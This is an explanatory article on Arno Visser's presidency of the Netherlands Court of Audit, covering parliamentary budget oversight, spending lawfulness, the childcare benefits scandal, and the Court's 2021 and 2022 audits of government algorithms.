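# Arno Visser on government algorithms, transparency and democratic oversight

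## Who is Arno Visser, and on whose behalf did he speak?

Arno Visser is a former Dutch politician who was president of the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) from 15 October 2015 until the end of 2022. The Court of Audit is the independent body that audits central government and reports to parliament. During his presidency it published its first audits of government algorithms, the sets of rules that computers follow to solve a problem or answer a question. In the same years a parliamentary inquiry established that the state had wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters. Visser spoke and wrote about both subjects and about whether parliament can see enough of what ministers do to hold them to account, and people listened largely because of the office he held.

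### From literature to auditing

Visser, born in 1966, studied theoretical and comparative literature at Groningen. Early in his career he was a consultant for the United Nations and KPMG, press officer for the parliamentary party of the VVD (the centre-right liberals), and political adviser to Hans Dijkstal, then interior minister and deputy prime minister, according to short biographies by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2013) and Forum (2016), the magazine of the employers' federation VNO-NCW. He sat in the House of Representatives for the VVD from 2003 to 2006 and was an alderman (a member of the municipal executive) in Almere from 2008 to 2013. On 27 November 2012 the House put him first on a list of three candidates for a vacant seat on the Court of Audit's board, as Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen Vacature Algemene Rekenkamer* (2012) records. He took the oath on 15 January 2013. The cabinet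 agreed to his nomination as president on 10 July 2015, and he took office on 15 October as the 23rd person in the post. He announced his resignation in November 2022, took leave of the staff on 15 December and formally left on 31 December. He was the first president since 1814 to leave for a reason other than retirement or death, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Farewell to Arno Visser* (2022).

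Visser left to chair Bouwend Nederland, the largest association of Dutch building and infrastructure companies. He told the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) that after ten years he wanted to work on "the great challenges we are facing as a country" and that the new post was "a concrete undertaking". A month later, in the 7 December column *Bij ons in Den Haag*, Tamminga (2022) wrote that the watchdog was turning into a lapdog. According to Tamminga, the builders wanted a former VVD politician who could get them access in The Hague, and Visser's audits had nothing to do with their choice.

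### What the Court of Audit may do

The Court of Audit has very wide powers to investigate but hardly any to compel. It is a High Council of State, which means the constitution gives it its own place, outside both government and parliament. According to a factsheet on its tasks (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), its auditors may see all information relevant to their work, including confidential papers, e-mails and automated systems. Access to those systems lets them examine an algorithm inside a ministry rather than just a description of it.

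The Court of Audit's investigative powers extend beyond the ministries to public bodies with a statutory task, organisations that receive state subsidies, loans or guarantees, and companies in which the state holds shares. The Court has no such powers over municipalities and provinces, even when they spend central government money, except for contributions from the EU budget. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's report on its activities in 2022, *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2022* (2023), Visser argued on national radio on 2 March 2022 for more countervailing power in municipalities, for instance through stronger local audit offices.

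The Court of Audit chooses its own subjects within its legal tasks. The House or a minister may ask for an investigation but cannot order one. With nearly 300 staff and a budget of about €30 million a year, the Court has to be selective. Each year it checks lawfulness (*rechtmatigheid*), meaning whether ministries collected, committed and spent money according to the rules. In the rest of its work, it examines whether policy achieved its aims and at what cost.

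The auditors may not judge politics. They take the decisions of parliament as given and do not say whether a policy is right or wrong. They may conclude that a law does not work as its makers intended, and recommend something better. A finding that a policy has failed to achieve its own aims can still do a minister more political damage than a speech from the opposition.

The Court of Audit also cannot make a minister act. In 2023 it found that 71% of its recommendations had led to action by a minister or state secretary. A minister can reject a finding outright, and the Court can then do little more than complain in public. It did so in May 2026, when it said a minister had responded defensively and did not recognise its conclusion (NL Times, 2026).

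The Court of Audit has one formal way to hold a minister to account. If it finds that a minister has spent or received money unlawfully, it can lodge an objection, which prevents it from approving the state's accounts. Rijksfinancien.nl's *Fiche Bezwaarprocedures Algemene Rekenkamer*, a guidance sheet on the procedure, explains how the objection can be lifted. The minister puts an indemnity bill before parliament and accounts for the irregularity in the explanatory memorandum and in the debate. If parliament passes the bill, the transaction becomes lawful retroactively, the objection lapses, and the Court of Audit can approve the accounts. The auditors can therefore force a minister to explain, but parliament decides whether the explanation is good enough.

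### From the budget to discharge

Parliament's role in this arrangement begins with the budget right, its right to authorise government spending before it happens. Under article 105 of the constitution, the state's budget is a law, so ministers cannot make it alone. According to papers of the Tweede Kamer, the House of Representatives, on the bill for the current Government Accounts Act, parliament authorises the budget article by article, and the amount for each article is a maximum.

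In the accounts for 2019, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2020) found that a minister had acquired shares without first informing parliament, although the law required this. Parliament approved the purchase later, so the Court of Audit added no formal note to its approval of the accounts. The timing still mattered, because parliament is in a weaker position when it votes on shares the state already owns than when it can still refuse the purchase.

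The Dutch government presents its spending plans on Budget Day, the third Tuesday in September. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Regularity audits*, it accounts for that spending some 18 months later, on Accountability Day (*Verantwoordingsdag*), the third Wednesday in May. On that day ministers publish their annual reports, and the Court of Audit publishes an opinion on the government's accounts and a report on each ministry.

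On 18 May 2022 Visser presented the results for the 2021 accounts to the full House in a speech, and the Court of Audit published 24 reports on them, along with an audit of nine government algorithms. Its staff and board members briefed the House's committees over the following weeks, and the House held its accountability debate on 9 June.

Discharge follows the debate. It is parliament's formal release of ministers from responsibility for a past year's finances. Rijksfinancien.nl's *Fiche Dechargeverlening door het parlement* treats it as a form of approval that belongs to the budget right. Both chambers must take an explicit decision, and they may not do so until they have the Court of Audit's report and its statement of approval. Discharge covers the policy and its financial consequences, as ministers have accounted for them in their annual reports. A thin annual report therefore weakens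 the whole procedure, because members of parliament then grant discharge without a full picture of the year.

Auditors cannot trace every euro, so the Court of Audit tolerates errors and uncertainties that together amount to no more than 1% of the state's spending or commitments. A commitment is a promise to pay later, such as a signed contract. An error is a breach of the rules that the auditors have established, and an uncertainty is a transaction for which they could not determine whether it followed the rules. In one of the 2019 cases of uncertainty, the economic affairs minister agreed to pay €90 million in advance to NAM, the company that extracted gas in Groningen, so that production could end sooner. The Court of Audit could not determine whether the amount was reasonable, so it classed the lawfulness of the deal as uncertain, which did not require showing that the state had overpaid.

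In 2021 the lawfulness of nearly 5% of all commitments, or €15.5 billion, was uncertain, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Regularity of expenditure under more pressure*. One per cent would have been a little over €3 billion. It was the third year in a row above the limit. Ministers could not show that they had followed the rules in committing the €15.5 billion, though this does not mean the money disappeared. The failing is still serious, because the system depends on ministers being able to show this. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that 10 of the 13 ministries did not have their books in order, after a year in which the government spent €33 billion on softening the effects of the pandemic. The problem has outlasted Visser's presidency. For 2025, NL Times reported, the Court of Audit found more than 99% of the money properly accounted for, but qualified its opinion because of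 €6.7 billion in errors and uncertainties among commitments, most of them at the Ministry of Defence.

### For parliament, and for the citizen

The president of the Court of Audit speaks on behalf of parliament, although parliament cannot give the Court orders. According to the official record of the Tweede Kamer for Accountability Day 2017, Visser told the House that the Court checks the accounts for the people's representatives "so that you can grant discharge".

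Visser also spoke on behalf of the public, whom parliament represents. When the cabinet named him president, he said that auditors had to "stand in the public's shoes" (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Arno Visser new President of the Court of Audit*, 2015). The Court's strategy for 2021 to 2025 made this a working rule. It takes citizens and businesses as the starting point of research and promises to explain, where possible, what the findings mean for them. Taking this citizen's perspective means judging a policy by its effects on the people subject to it, as well as by rules and accounts.

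The same strategy keeps parliament as the Court of Audit's primary audience. Members of the public can send the Court information, which it may use in an investigation already under way, but they cannot require it to take up their case. Parents in dispute with the tax authority had to look elsewhere for help, and for a long time they found little.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority was responsible for paying out childcare benefit, a state contribution to parents' daycare costs. For years it took an "all or nothing" approach to fraud, reclaiming large sums from parents who in many cases had made at most an administrative mistake. Tens of thousands of parents were victims, and many families went into debt. After two weeks of public hearings in November 2020, a parliamentary committee presented its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), on 17 December.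 In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, the committee's chairman, van Dam (2020), blamed all three branches of the state. Parliament and cabinet had made harsh laws with too little room for individual circumstances, the ministries had run the benefit as a mass process, and until October 2019 the administrative courts had upheld harsher treatment than was strictly required by law. The committee also found that the ministries' records were in disorder. It concluded that in several instances the wish for a particular legal or political outcome had influenced the information given to the House, to people who filed freedom-of-information requests and even to judges. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021, but Rutte also led the next government.

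### Telling his words from the Court's

Visser set out his views in his Accountability Day speeches, which are in the official records of the House, and in essays he wrote around the New Year for the weekly EW, formerly Elsevier. In one essay, *Better accounts better democracy*, Visser (2018) argued that the government uses outdated rules to account for taxes. Another, whose title translates as "The dark side of the moon", appeared on 8 January 2022. He also gave lectures and newspaper and radio interviews, and wrote forewords to publications by others.

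A board of three runs the Court of Audit. In 2022 its members were Visser, who was president, Ewout Irrgang and Barbara Joziasse. The Court's reports are decisions of that board and may not reflect Visser's private views on every point, whereas his essays and interviews are his own. The 2022 activity report also separates the two, listing the institution's publications in one appendix and board members' essays, interviews and talks in another.

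Visser chose the words of his Accountability Day speeches, but he was presenting the board's findings. The activity report lists his 2022 speech among the institution's dealings with parliament, separately from his essays and interviews. It is safest to attribute the findings in these speeches to the Court of Audit and the framing to Visser.

Even in his essays, Visser was not writing entirely as a private citizen. According to the activity report, board members write and speak in public to highlight the institution's role and draw attention to its work. In 2015 Visser said that public money should go hand in hand with public accountability, and in 2022 the factsheet gave nearly the same sentence as the Court of Audit's guiding principle. It is impossible to tell from the wording whether he took it from the Court or the Court took it from him.

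The separation needs particular care on algorithms. When the audit of nine algorithms came out in May 2022, Irrgang gave the newspaper Trouw an interview about it, while Visser spoke to Het Financieele Dagblad about the accounts as a whole. Irrgang became acting president on 1 January 2023, and Pieter Duisenberg took over on 5 September of that year (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Pieter Duisenberg starts as the new president*, 2023). The institution's later statements on algorithms date from after Visser's time, even if they sound like him.

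## Why did he think parliament could not see what the government was doing?

Visser described public money as an exchange. Citizens pay taxes on trust, parliament allows ministers to spend the money, and ministers owe an explanation in return. He said roughly this to Scheer (2016) in *‘Je moet weten of de overheid geld vermorst’*, an interview for the employers' magazine Forum. If the explanation is missing, late or given in figures that nobody can compare with others, members of parliament cannot judge what the money achieved, and voters cannot judge their representatives. In *The Great Disappearing Act*, a 2017 essay from the Netherlands Court of Audit, he called it "virtually impossible to say whether our taxes are spent wisely".

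He blamed the way politicians had organised government more than dishonesty. Thirty years of reorganisation, meant to make the state smaller and more effective, had spread public money across many bodies. Politicians had put public services at arm's length so that they could run more like companies, and ministries and the House had often failed to agree on what information those services would supply. He told Scheer that the reorganisation was perhaps worse than the problems it was meant to solve.

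### A railway and several hundred tax schemes

His example in 2016 was the Betuwe railway, a freight line from the port of Rotterdam to the German border. No overview of its running costs existed, so the Court of Audit compiled one. It found that running the line had so far cost about €250 million more than expected. The House had heard only that costs were "significantly" higher, although figures existed. Visser partly attributed this to the route the money took, from the ministry to the rail manager ProRail and on to other subsidiaries. He also thought members could have pressed for a number. But he conceded that the House has little historical overview, whereas the Court of Audit can follow a subject through several parliaments.

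Somebody had the figures for the railway, but according to Visser, nobody had them for tax schemes. A tax scheme, such as a deduction or an exemption, costs the state money that it never collects, so parliament does not authorise the cost each year as it does a ministry's spending. In an interview summarised by Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, he said that the Court of Audit had asked how many schemes there were in income tax and VAT, and the answer was nearly 500, worth at least €100 billion. He singled out the expatriate scheme, a tax break for employees recruited abroad, which cost a few hundred million euros a year and, he said, was found on investigation to yield nothing.

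His numbers varied. In *Politiek, bevrijd ons uit fiscale detentie!*, Visser (2019) counted more than 200 schemes meant to influence behaviour or purchasing power, worth tens of billions. His choice of which schemes to count may explain the difference. He also judged the expatriate scheme more harshly than he usually judged such schemes. In 2021 he told the House only that it was unclear whether the four schemes the auditors had just examined had the intended effect, and a scheme may still have some effect even if none has been proven.

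Much more is now known. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Nu presteren voor de toekomst* (2026) lists 200 schemes, of which the government monitors 125, worth €185 billion in 2025. Of the 116 schemes that had been evaluated, 53 were rated poorly. Those 53 were worth €85 billion, which the Court has since revised to €89 billion, and scrapping or changing them could bring in up to €35 billion a year. Ignorance was therefore only part of the problem, because cabinet and parliament now know that dozens of schemes work badly and have still left most of that money in place. Visser had anticipated this with the expatriate scheme, when he asked why the country simply carried on with it.

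### Half the story

Visser thought central government kept the wrong kind of accounts, so even complete and punctual ones would not have satisfied him. In his essay on accounting rules, Visser (2018) acknowledged that ministries spent more than 99% of their money according to the rules, but asked what use accurate figures are "if they only tell half the story".

Central government records the money it receives and spends each year, plus the commitments it enters into. Visser compared this to a student noting monthly income, spending and when tuition fees are due. He wanted accrual accounting, which spreads the cost of a purchase over the years the state uses it and also records what the state owns and owes. His example was the purchase of 37 fighter aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that they cost €3 billion and should last 30 years. Cash accounts show €3 billion when the state pays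 and nothing afterwards, while accrual accounts show a cost of €100 million a year and the aircraft's remaining value on a balance sheet. If extra missions wear the aircraft out in 20 years, the yearly cost rises to €150 million, and parliament can see the missions' effect on the fleet.

Visser argued that the existing method had already hidden problems. Within ten years, the agency for roads and waterways had twice run up deficits of billions of euros and postponed maintenance, but the official figures had not shown the shortfall.

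Visser also complained that public bodies kept their books in different ways. National rules require provinces and municipalities to use accrual accounting, but central government, which makes those rules, does not use it. In a national programme for cleaner air, central government passed money to provinces, which passed it to municipalities, and the three did not all account for it in the same way. The minister therefore had only a limited idea of the total spent and no overall understanding of how the measures affected air quality. Visser called accounting a channel of communication between ministers and the House, which works only if both sides use terms with the same meaning.

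His argument that accrual accounting would lead to better decisions is good for things that last, such as aircraft, roads and buildings, but weaker for his other examples. Accrual accounting would not have made a minister name the extra cost of the Betuwe railway, and it cannot show whether a tax break changes anyone's behaviour. It also depends on estimates, such as the life of an aircraft, which can be wrong.

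A committee set up by the Court of Audit and the then finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, had recommended introducing accrual accounting in steps, but this has not happened. In its 2026 report, the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote that there is still a poor view of what the state owns because accrual accounts are lacking. Visser's successor, Pieter Duisenberg, made the same complaint about cash accounting in Management Scope's *‘A passion for accountability’* in summer 2026.

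### Permission first

The Tweede Kamer's *Aanbieding van de verantwoordingsstukken voor het jaar 2020* contains the speech in which Visser presented the results for 2020 on 19 May 2021. Errors and uncertainties had reached 2.5% of commitments, or €9 billion, and just over 1.5% of expenditure, or €4.3 billion. Both exceeded the 1% tolerance limit, which had not happened since the financial crisis of 2008. At the health ministry, receipts were missing for goods such as ventilators, and it was unclear whether the number of coronavirus tests matched the invoices the minister had paid.

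Visser accepted that ministers had needed to act fast, and said that much had gone well. But the auditors' standards had not changed, and necessity "does not break all laws", least of all parliament's right to approve spending. A state secretary announced on social media that victims of the benefits scandal would be compensated, as the cabinet's letter went to the House. Parents could then reasonably count on the money, and parliament could hardly refuse it.

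Visser cited the Great Privilege of 1477, a charter that Mary of Burgundy granted to the States General of the Low Countries, in support of his argument. In his summary, it required the ruler to get the States' consent before acting. He had given the previous Speaker a copy in 2020, when he also warned the House to look after its own interests. A year later he remarked that he no longer saw it hanging there, and the new Speaker promised to look for it.

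Visser pointed out that the law has a separate procedure for urgent spending, which lets ministers act before parliament votes if they inform both chambers first. This makes his position harder to dismiss as pedantry, since a letter to parliament need not delay a shipment of ventilators.

### Dead souls

A year later, Visser said he felt uneasy about the approval itself, because "on paper we approve what in reality is not going well". His speech is in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanbieding van de verantwoordingsstukken voor het jaar 2021* (2022). Errors and uncertainties had fallen to just over 1% of expenditure, about €3.3 billion, but had nearly doubled to 4.83% of commitments, or €15.5 billion, the figure that made the news.

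Visser explained that when the Court of Audit approves such accounts, it means that the auditors have finished their work and parliament can now deal with the accounts. It does not mean that policy worked or that the auditors found everything in order. According to the court's 2026 report, the constitution does not allow it to reject the accounts. It can withhold approval in exceptional cases, or add a note that draws parliament's attention to a problem before discharge.

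Visser used Nikolai Gogol's novel *Dead Souls* to show what can go wrong when records don't match reality. Its hero buys dead serfs from landowners because their names are still on the register and he can use them as security for a large loan. Visser said the book can be read as a satire on bureaucracy and greed, but that nobody in it questions serfdom itself, which is far worse than the haggling. This was a strong comparison to put to a democratic parliament, and he softened it by adding that the Netherlands, unlike Gogol's Russia, is free to question its own system.

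The best example in the speech was the €8.5 billion that parliament allocated to help pupils catch up after the pandemic. The House approved the money without agreeing with the minister how it should be used or how to tell whether pupils had caught up. The Court of Audit warned about this in a letter, and its later research confirmed the concern. When the minister for primary and secondary education then promised clear objectives and indicators, Visser called it almost a breakthrough.

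He had studied literature, and he did not think his own reports were reality either. In his farewell speech that December, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit, he told the staff that a report, like a painting or a novel, is "a product of imagination that makes you think".

### Speed, complexity and an absent member

Ministers defended the haste. Wopke Hoekstra, finance minister in 2021, said that time had always been the enemy and that slower measures would have done more damage to society. His successor, Sigrid Kaag, said in 2022 that cabinet, parliament and society had all wanted to help people quickly, and conceded that speed had sometimes come at the expense of the usual care.

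One pandemic scheme suggests that speed and lawfulness can go together. The social affairs minister introduced a wage subsidy within weeks in early 2020 and paid large advances. The Court of Audit reported in 2026 that there were no great uncertainties about lawfulness when the ministry settled those advances years later.

However, the emergency procedure Visser relied on also had a weakness. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verantwoordingsdebat over het jaar 2021* in June 2022, Eelco Heinen, then a member for the VVD, said that the cabinet had used the procedure 40 times in 2020 and 59 times in 2021. By then the cabinet was also using it for school ventilation and an expiring lease at the foreign ministry. Heinen said his wife would not accept it if he bought a car and told her there had been no time for "family authorisation".

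The interior minister offered a different defence, writing to the auditors that "government is a complex whole". Visser told the House that this was true, but that people had made government complex and could make it simple again. His answer was incomplete, because some of the complexity comes from the interests that a government has to reconcile. Duisenberg, who wants clear goals as much as Visser did, told Management Scope that governing the public sector is many times more complex than running a company.

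Some members thought the House should examine its own conduct. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verantwoordingsdebat over het jaar 2020*, Tony van Dijck of the far-right PVV said that the cabinet had trampled on parliament's budget right. Joost Sneller of the liberal party D66 asked what Van Dijck had done about the health ministry's finances in some fifteen years as spokesman on public spending. A year later, Sneller told Van Dijck that he had voted to revive the committee on public expenditure but had not attended any of its meetings since the previous Accountability Day. Van Dijck replied that he scrutinised the government all year round, and that solutions were the finance minister's job.

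Van Dijck also claimed in 2022 that the state had unlawfully spent nearly €20 billion. He could only have reached that figure by adding commitments, which are promises to pay, to actual expenditure and by treating every uncertainty as a breach. Dutch News' *€15.5 billion in government spending is ‘not properly accounted for’* (2022) likewise counted commitments as spending.

### The accounts in 2026

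Lawfulness has improved a good deal since Visser's last speech, though commitments have exceeded the limit every year since 2019.

| Year of the accounts | Errors and uncertainties in expenditure | Errors and uncertainties in commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | just over 1.5% (€4.3 billion) | 2.5% (€9 billion) |
| 2021 | just over 1% (€3.3 billion) | 4.83% (€15.5 billion) |
| 2025 | 0.54% (€2.0 billion) | 1.33% (€6.7 billion) |

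The figure for commitments rose from 1.05% in 2024, mainly because the defence minister awarded contracts directly to suppliers without properly justifying the exception. Parliament has gained more control over urgent spending. Ministers submitted 63 separate emergency budgets in 2021 and six in 2025, and in many cases they waited for both chambers to agree. Heinen, by then finance minister, told the House in May 2026 that its budget right was stronger, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanbieding van de verantwoordingsstukken voor het jaar 2025* (2026).

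Reporting on results has improved less. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Serious problems implementing government policy at 3 ministries* (2025) found that ministers reported few results and that parliament struggled to follow their measures. A year later, many annual reports contained concrete goals but often showed only whether a process had run as planned. The climate minister reported plainly that current policy would cut emissions by 46.8% to 54.5% by 2030, short of the 55% target. The minister for foreign trade gave no target, amount or result for strengthening the country's trading position.

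The auditors found in 2026 that the House still makes little use of the periodic reports that bring policy evaluations together. Duisenberg's explanation is that a politician who sets a specific goal and misses it is soon criticized in the House, so "a vague ambition is politically safer".

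## What did he and the Court of Audit say about government algorithms?

Visser himself said very little about algorithms. In his 2022 Accountability Day speech, he told the House that it would also receive "an additional study on algorithms". The official record of the Tweede Kamer contains no other reference to the subject in that speech. He did not mention algorithms in his speech a year earlier, according to the Tweede Kamer (2021).

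He did talk about related subjects. In 2022 he listed IT management among the government's stubborn problems, and he credited the interior ministry with better information security now that its political and official leaders were paying attention. He also told the House that on 7 April the Court of Audit had lodged an objection over the TVL, a pandemic scheme that helped businesses with their fixed costs. The auditors could not establish that the payments were lawful, but the minister later showed that they were. One of the nine algorithms in that day's "additional study" assessed TVL applications, but Visser did not mention the link.

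In his foreword to the Algemene Rekenkamer's report on its work in 2021, he wrote that IT and data management would become more prominent in its audits. When the Algemene Rekenkamer (2021) sent parliament its first report on algorithms, he also signed the two-sentence cover letter, which contains no opinion.

Visser's fullest statement may have been the Digital Citizenship Lecture of November 2021, but no text or report of it seems to be publicly available, only the introduction. In that introduction, *Inleidende speech Ivo Roefs*, Roefs (2021) argued that government should build digital services in small steps and stop commissioning gigantic projects. Roefs chaired both the foundation that organised the lecture and the trade association of digital agencies that had set up the foundation. He assumed that Visser would welcome this argument, but that isn't evidence of what Visser went on to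 say.

The detailed position on algorithms is the Court of Audit's rather than Visser's own, since others did much of the public explaining. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, presented the Court's findings at an international conference on 30 November 2021. On Accountability Day 2022, Corien Prins, chair of the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an advisory body, gave the talk about digitalisation. Prins (2022) told members of parliament that the documents in their hands were only prints of digital originals, which drew on data from countless electronic files.

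### What the ministries reported

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Why are we auditing algorithms?* (2020) announced its first audit of the societal effects of algorithms in February 2020. That month a court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting fraud, because it intruded too far on people's privacy. (An English summary by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) describes the ruling as one about discrimination, but the Dutch report gives privacy as the ground.)

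The Algemene Rekenkamer published the results in *Aandacht voor algoritmes* on 26 January 2021. The auditors wanted to "demystify" algorithms. They asked ministries to list their predictive algorithms, which estimate what will happen, and their prescriptive ones, which work out what should happen. The list was to include only algorithms with a substantial effect on government action, or on decisions about a particular case, person or company.

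Ministries and their agencies supplied the auditors with many dozens of algorithms. About 60% were predictive, roughly a third involved automatic decisions, and at most 10% were technically advanced. The auditors found no fully self-learning algorithms, meaning ones that carry out policy without human involvement.

Half of the algorithms automated administration or applied simple legislation. The Cultural Heritage Agency, for instance, used a decision tree (a series of if-then rules) to determine whether owners of listed houses qualified for a subsidy. Others helped agencies run their operations, such as by forecasting how many people would phone a call centre. The rest helped officials decide where to look more closely. The foreign ministry used one to sort visa applications into promising and risky, and an official then checked each application.

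This inventory covered only what ministries chose to report, and the Court of Audit did not present it as complete. The survey questionnaire, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Vragenlijst Zicht op Algoritmes*, relied heavily on the ministries' judgement. In one completed copy, a ministry answered that its central department, the National Archives and the Royal Library all used algorithms, but that none affected government action or individual decisions. The inventory would therefore have missed any algorithm that a ministry wrongly thought harmless.

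The Court of Audit's conclusion about automatic decisions was also too reassuring. It wrote that they occurred only in simple administrative tasks "without any impact" on citizens, and elsewhere in the same report that they had no *substantial* impact. But it had asked only for algorithms that did have a substantial impact, and getting or being refused a subsidy matters to the applicant. A year later, it wrote that simple algorithms can have consequences as great as those of complicated ones.

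The more damaging finding was that almost all ministries admitted their central departments had no good picture of the algorithms in use. Staff who carried out policy often developed them from the bottom up, and senior officials knew little about the process. A minister in that position cannot limit the risks in time or tell parliament much about the algorithms.

### A framework and three trials

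Staff at many ministries wanted a common standard. They had general rules for privacy and information security, but struggled to apply them to algorithms. In September 2020 the Court of Audit and three government partners brought 30 experts together to sort out the terminology. The Court then combined existing rules and guidelines into an audit framework. The framework covers five perspectives and links each risk to questions an auditor can ask an organisation.

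Under governance and accountability, auditors check who is responsible for an algorithm, what it is for and what the government has agreed with outside suppliers. Under model and data, they check the quality of the data, possible bias in it, and whether anyone tests the results. The privacy questions come largely from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. IT general controls are ordinary precautions such as access rights, password management and backups. The Court of Audit attached four ethical principles to the risks under the other headings instead of writing separate questions about ethics. The principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability together with transparency.

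The auditors tried the framework on three algorithms. A decision tree advised officials on which people's applications needed extra checks, a rating system picked out objects that performed abnormally for inspectors to look at, and an image-recognition system controlled access to a site or building. Because it was testing the framework, the Court of Audit did not give verdicts on the individual algorithms.

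The three algorithms did well on privacy and worst on IT general controls. Two of the three owners could not adequately show that they had the risks under control. One reason was outsourcing. Officials trusted the outside party to have arranged things properly but could not quickly produce proof. The auditors also found that privacy experts and programmers usually took part in developing algorithms, while lawyers and policy advisers often did not. Measures against bias in the data were frequently missing.

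### Does an algorithm have to be a black box?

A black box is a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. The Court of Audit concluded that the algorithms it had examined were not black boxes, because its auditors had been able to inspect and assess them. It also argued that developers choose how explainable an algorithm will be, and that an organisation that insists on explainability from the start can know which data the algorithm uses, how the model works and what effect the results have. An algorithm may even be easier to check than an official, because its instructions are written down, while an official's reasons often are not.

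The argument is convincing for a decision tree but much less so for deep learning, in which a computer learns which features of the data matter. Catholijn Jonker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Delft and Leiden, explained the difference to senators in October 2021, while guests from the Court of Audit attended or watched online. According to the Senate's record of the hearings, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (Eerste Kamer, 2021), she said that people can check and explain systems built from written rules because people put the knowledge there. In a neural network, the knowledge is spread over many connected points, and nobody can identify the one that led to a particular result. A face-recognition system that classifies people by risk might be relying on skin colour, a headscarf or the background of the photograph.

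Jonker added that deep-learning systems often perform better, so choosing an explainable system can mean accepting lower accuracy. The Court of Audit wrote that the owners of all three algorithms had weighed this trade-off. But none of the three was self-learning, so its finding is of little use for judging the systems that worry people most.

To comply with privacy law, one organisation in these trials had not kept its data, so the auditors could no longer verify for themselves that its algorithm was fair. Deleting personal data protects people, but it also destroys evidence of how the government treated them. The Court of Audit suggested that independent auditors already needed a change in the law for complex algorithms.

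In another case, officials deliberately used an algorithm that flagged that something was wrong with a person's application but not what, so that they would investigate with an open mind. This is a sensible precaution against rubber-stamping, but it also means that the official cannot tell the applicant what triggered the check.

The Court of Audit was more critical when it considered the citizen's perspective. People did not know where to ask about an algorithm, report an error in their data or object to a result. Privacy statements, registers of data processing and assessments of privacy risks were hard to find and hard for laypeople to understand. Legislation sometimes set out which variables an algorithm used, but few people can easily read it. The auditors found that one organisation had made a real effort to inform citizens, with a list of frequently asked questions and a video.

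They recommended that the cabinet tell people, in one logical place, which data each algorithm uses, roughly how it works and what effect it has. They also recognised that explaining an algorithm in too much detail may help people commit fraud.

### Nine algorithms

The Court of Audit's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) applied the framework to nine algorithms already in use. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element. The auditors chose algorithms that greatly affected people or businesses and that they thought were most likely to be used improperly, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole government.

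| Organisation | What the algorithm helps to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Assess medical fitness to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Match traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alert municipalities to possible irregularities in social assistance | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assess TVL applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
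| Benefits department | Assess applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assess applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predict where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts, including bias and privacy |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Find out whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several counts, including outsourcing |
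| National Office for Identity Data | Judge the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including outsourcing and privacy |

The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple, as were four of the six that failed. In three of those, the organisations could not adequately show that only the right employees could access the algorithm and its data or change the algorithm. Someone without authority might alter the rules for a pension or a benefit, and the people affected would have no way of knowing.

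The Court of Audit uses "bias" to mean undesirable systematic errors that affect everyone or particular groups. It gave the example of an agency that used to pursue cohabitation fraud more intensively than other fraud. An algorithm trained on the agency's records will be better at predicting that kind of fraud. If women commit it more often, the agency will check women more, find more offences among them and so discriminate. Most of the nine organisations did not check for bias. The police had collected data on nationality that they did not need or use in their calculations.

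An organisation that outsources an algorithm should record what the software must do and who is responsible for what, and then monitor whether it still works. The National Office for Identity Data had no clear agreements with the supplier that developed and managed its algorithm for checking passport photographs, and could not verify that the algorithm judged them correctly. If the software rejected good photographs of people with dark skin more often than those of others, these people would have to return with new photographs, and the office would have no reliable way of noticing the pattern or answering a complaint. The auditors did not find that this had happened, but the office could not rule it out.

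The Algemene Rekenkamer wrote that this algorithm had become a black box for the office. A year earlier, the Rekenkamer had treated black boxes as a problem that good design could prevent. Here the cause was a poor contract that gave the office no right to examine the algorithm, so even a perfectly explainable model would not have helped.

The Court of Audit also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The health minister had halted a trial in which the Social Insurance Bank looked for possible misuse of personal care budgets, because a national version needed a change in the law. The Court pointed out that halting the trial meant more manual work and fewer warnings of abuse. It described the drawbacks fairly, but the right response to them is to change the law before going ahead.

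### Inspecting, answering and objecting

People who call for transparent algorithms may want auditors to be able to inspect them, ministers to be able to answer for them, or the people affected to be able to understand and contest decisions. An algorithm that is open to auditors can still be incomprehensible to someone whose application it helped to reject.

The framework is strongest on inspection. Auditors can use it to examine the model, the data, the access rights and the record of changes. It also covers much of what a minister needs to answer questions, such as a clear purpose, named responsibilities, monitoring and agreements with suppliers. The Court of Audit held that ministers remain responsible when they outsource, and recommended that they explicitly consider algorithms when supervising arm's-length bodies.

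The audit framework offers much less to the people affected by an algorithm. The Court of Audit summarised its 2022 results under twelve elements, from risk assessment to backups. None of them covered whether people receive reasons for a decision or can challenge it. The closest was a privacy policy, but published policies usually contained nothing about specific algorithms. The framework does include explainability among its ethical principles. But the driving-test office's pass mostly means that the office manages its risks properly, and does not guarantee that someone it finds unfit to drive will understand why.

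Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Dutch data protection authority, wanted the government to always disclose when it had used an algorithm in a decision, according to the IT magazine Computable. He said judges and objection committees should be critical of such decisions, and that more openness would have spared people a great deal of suffering from the fraud-risk algorithms used by the tax authority and DUO, which handles student grants.

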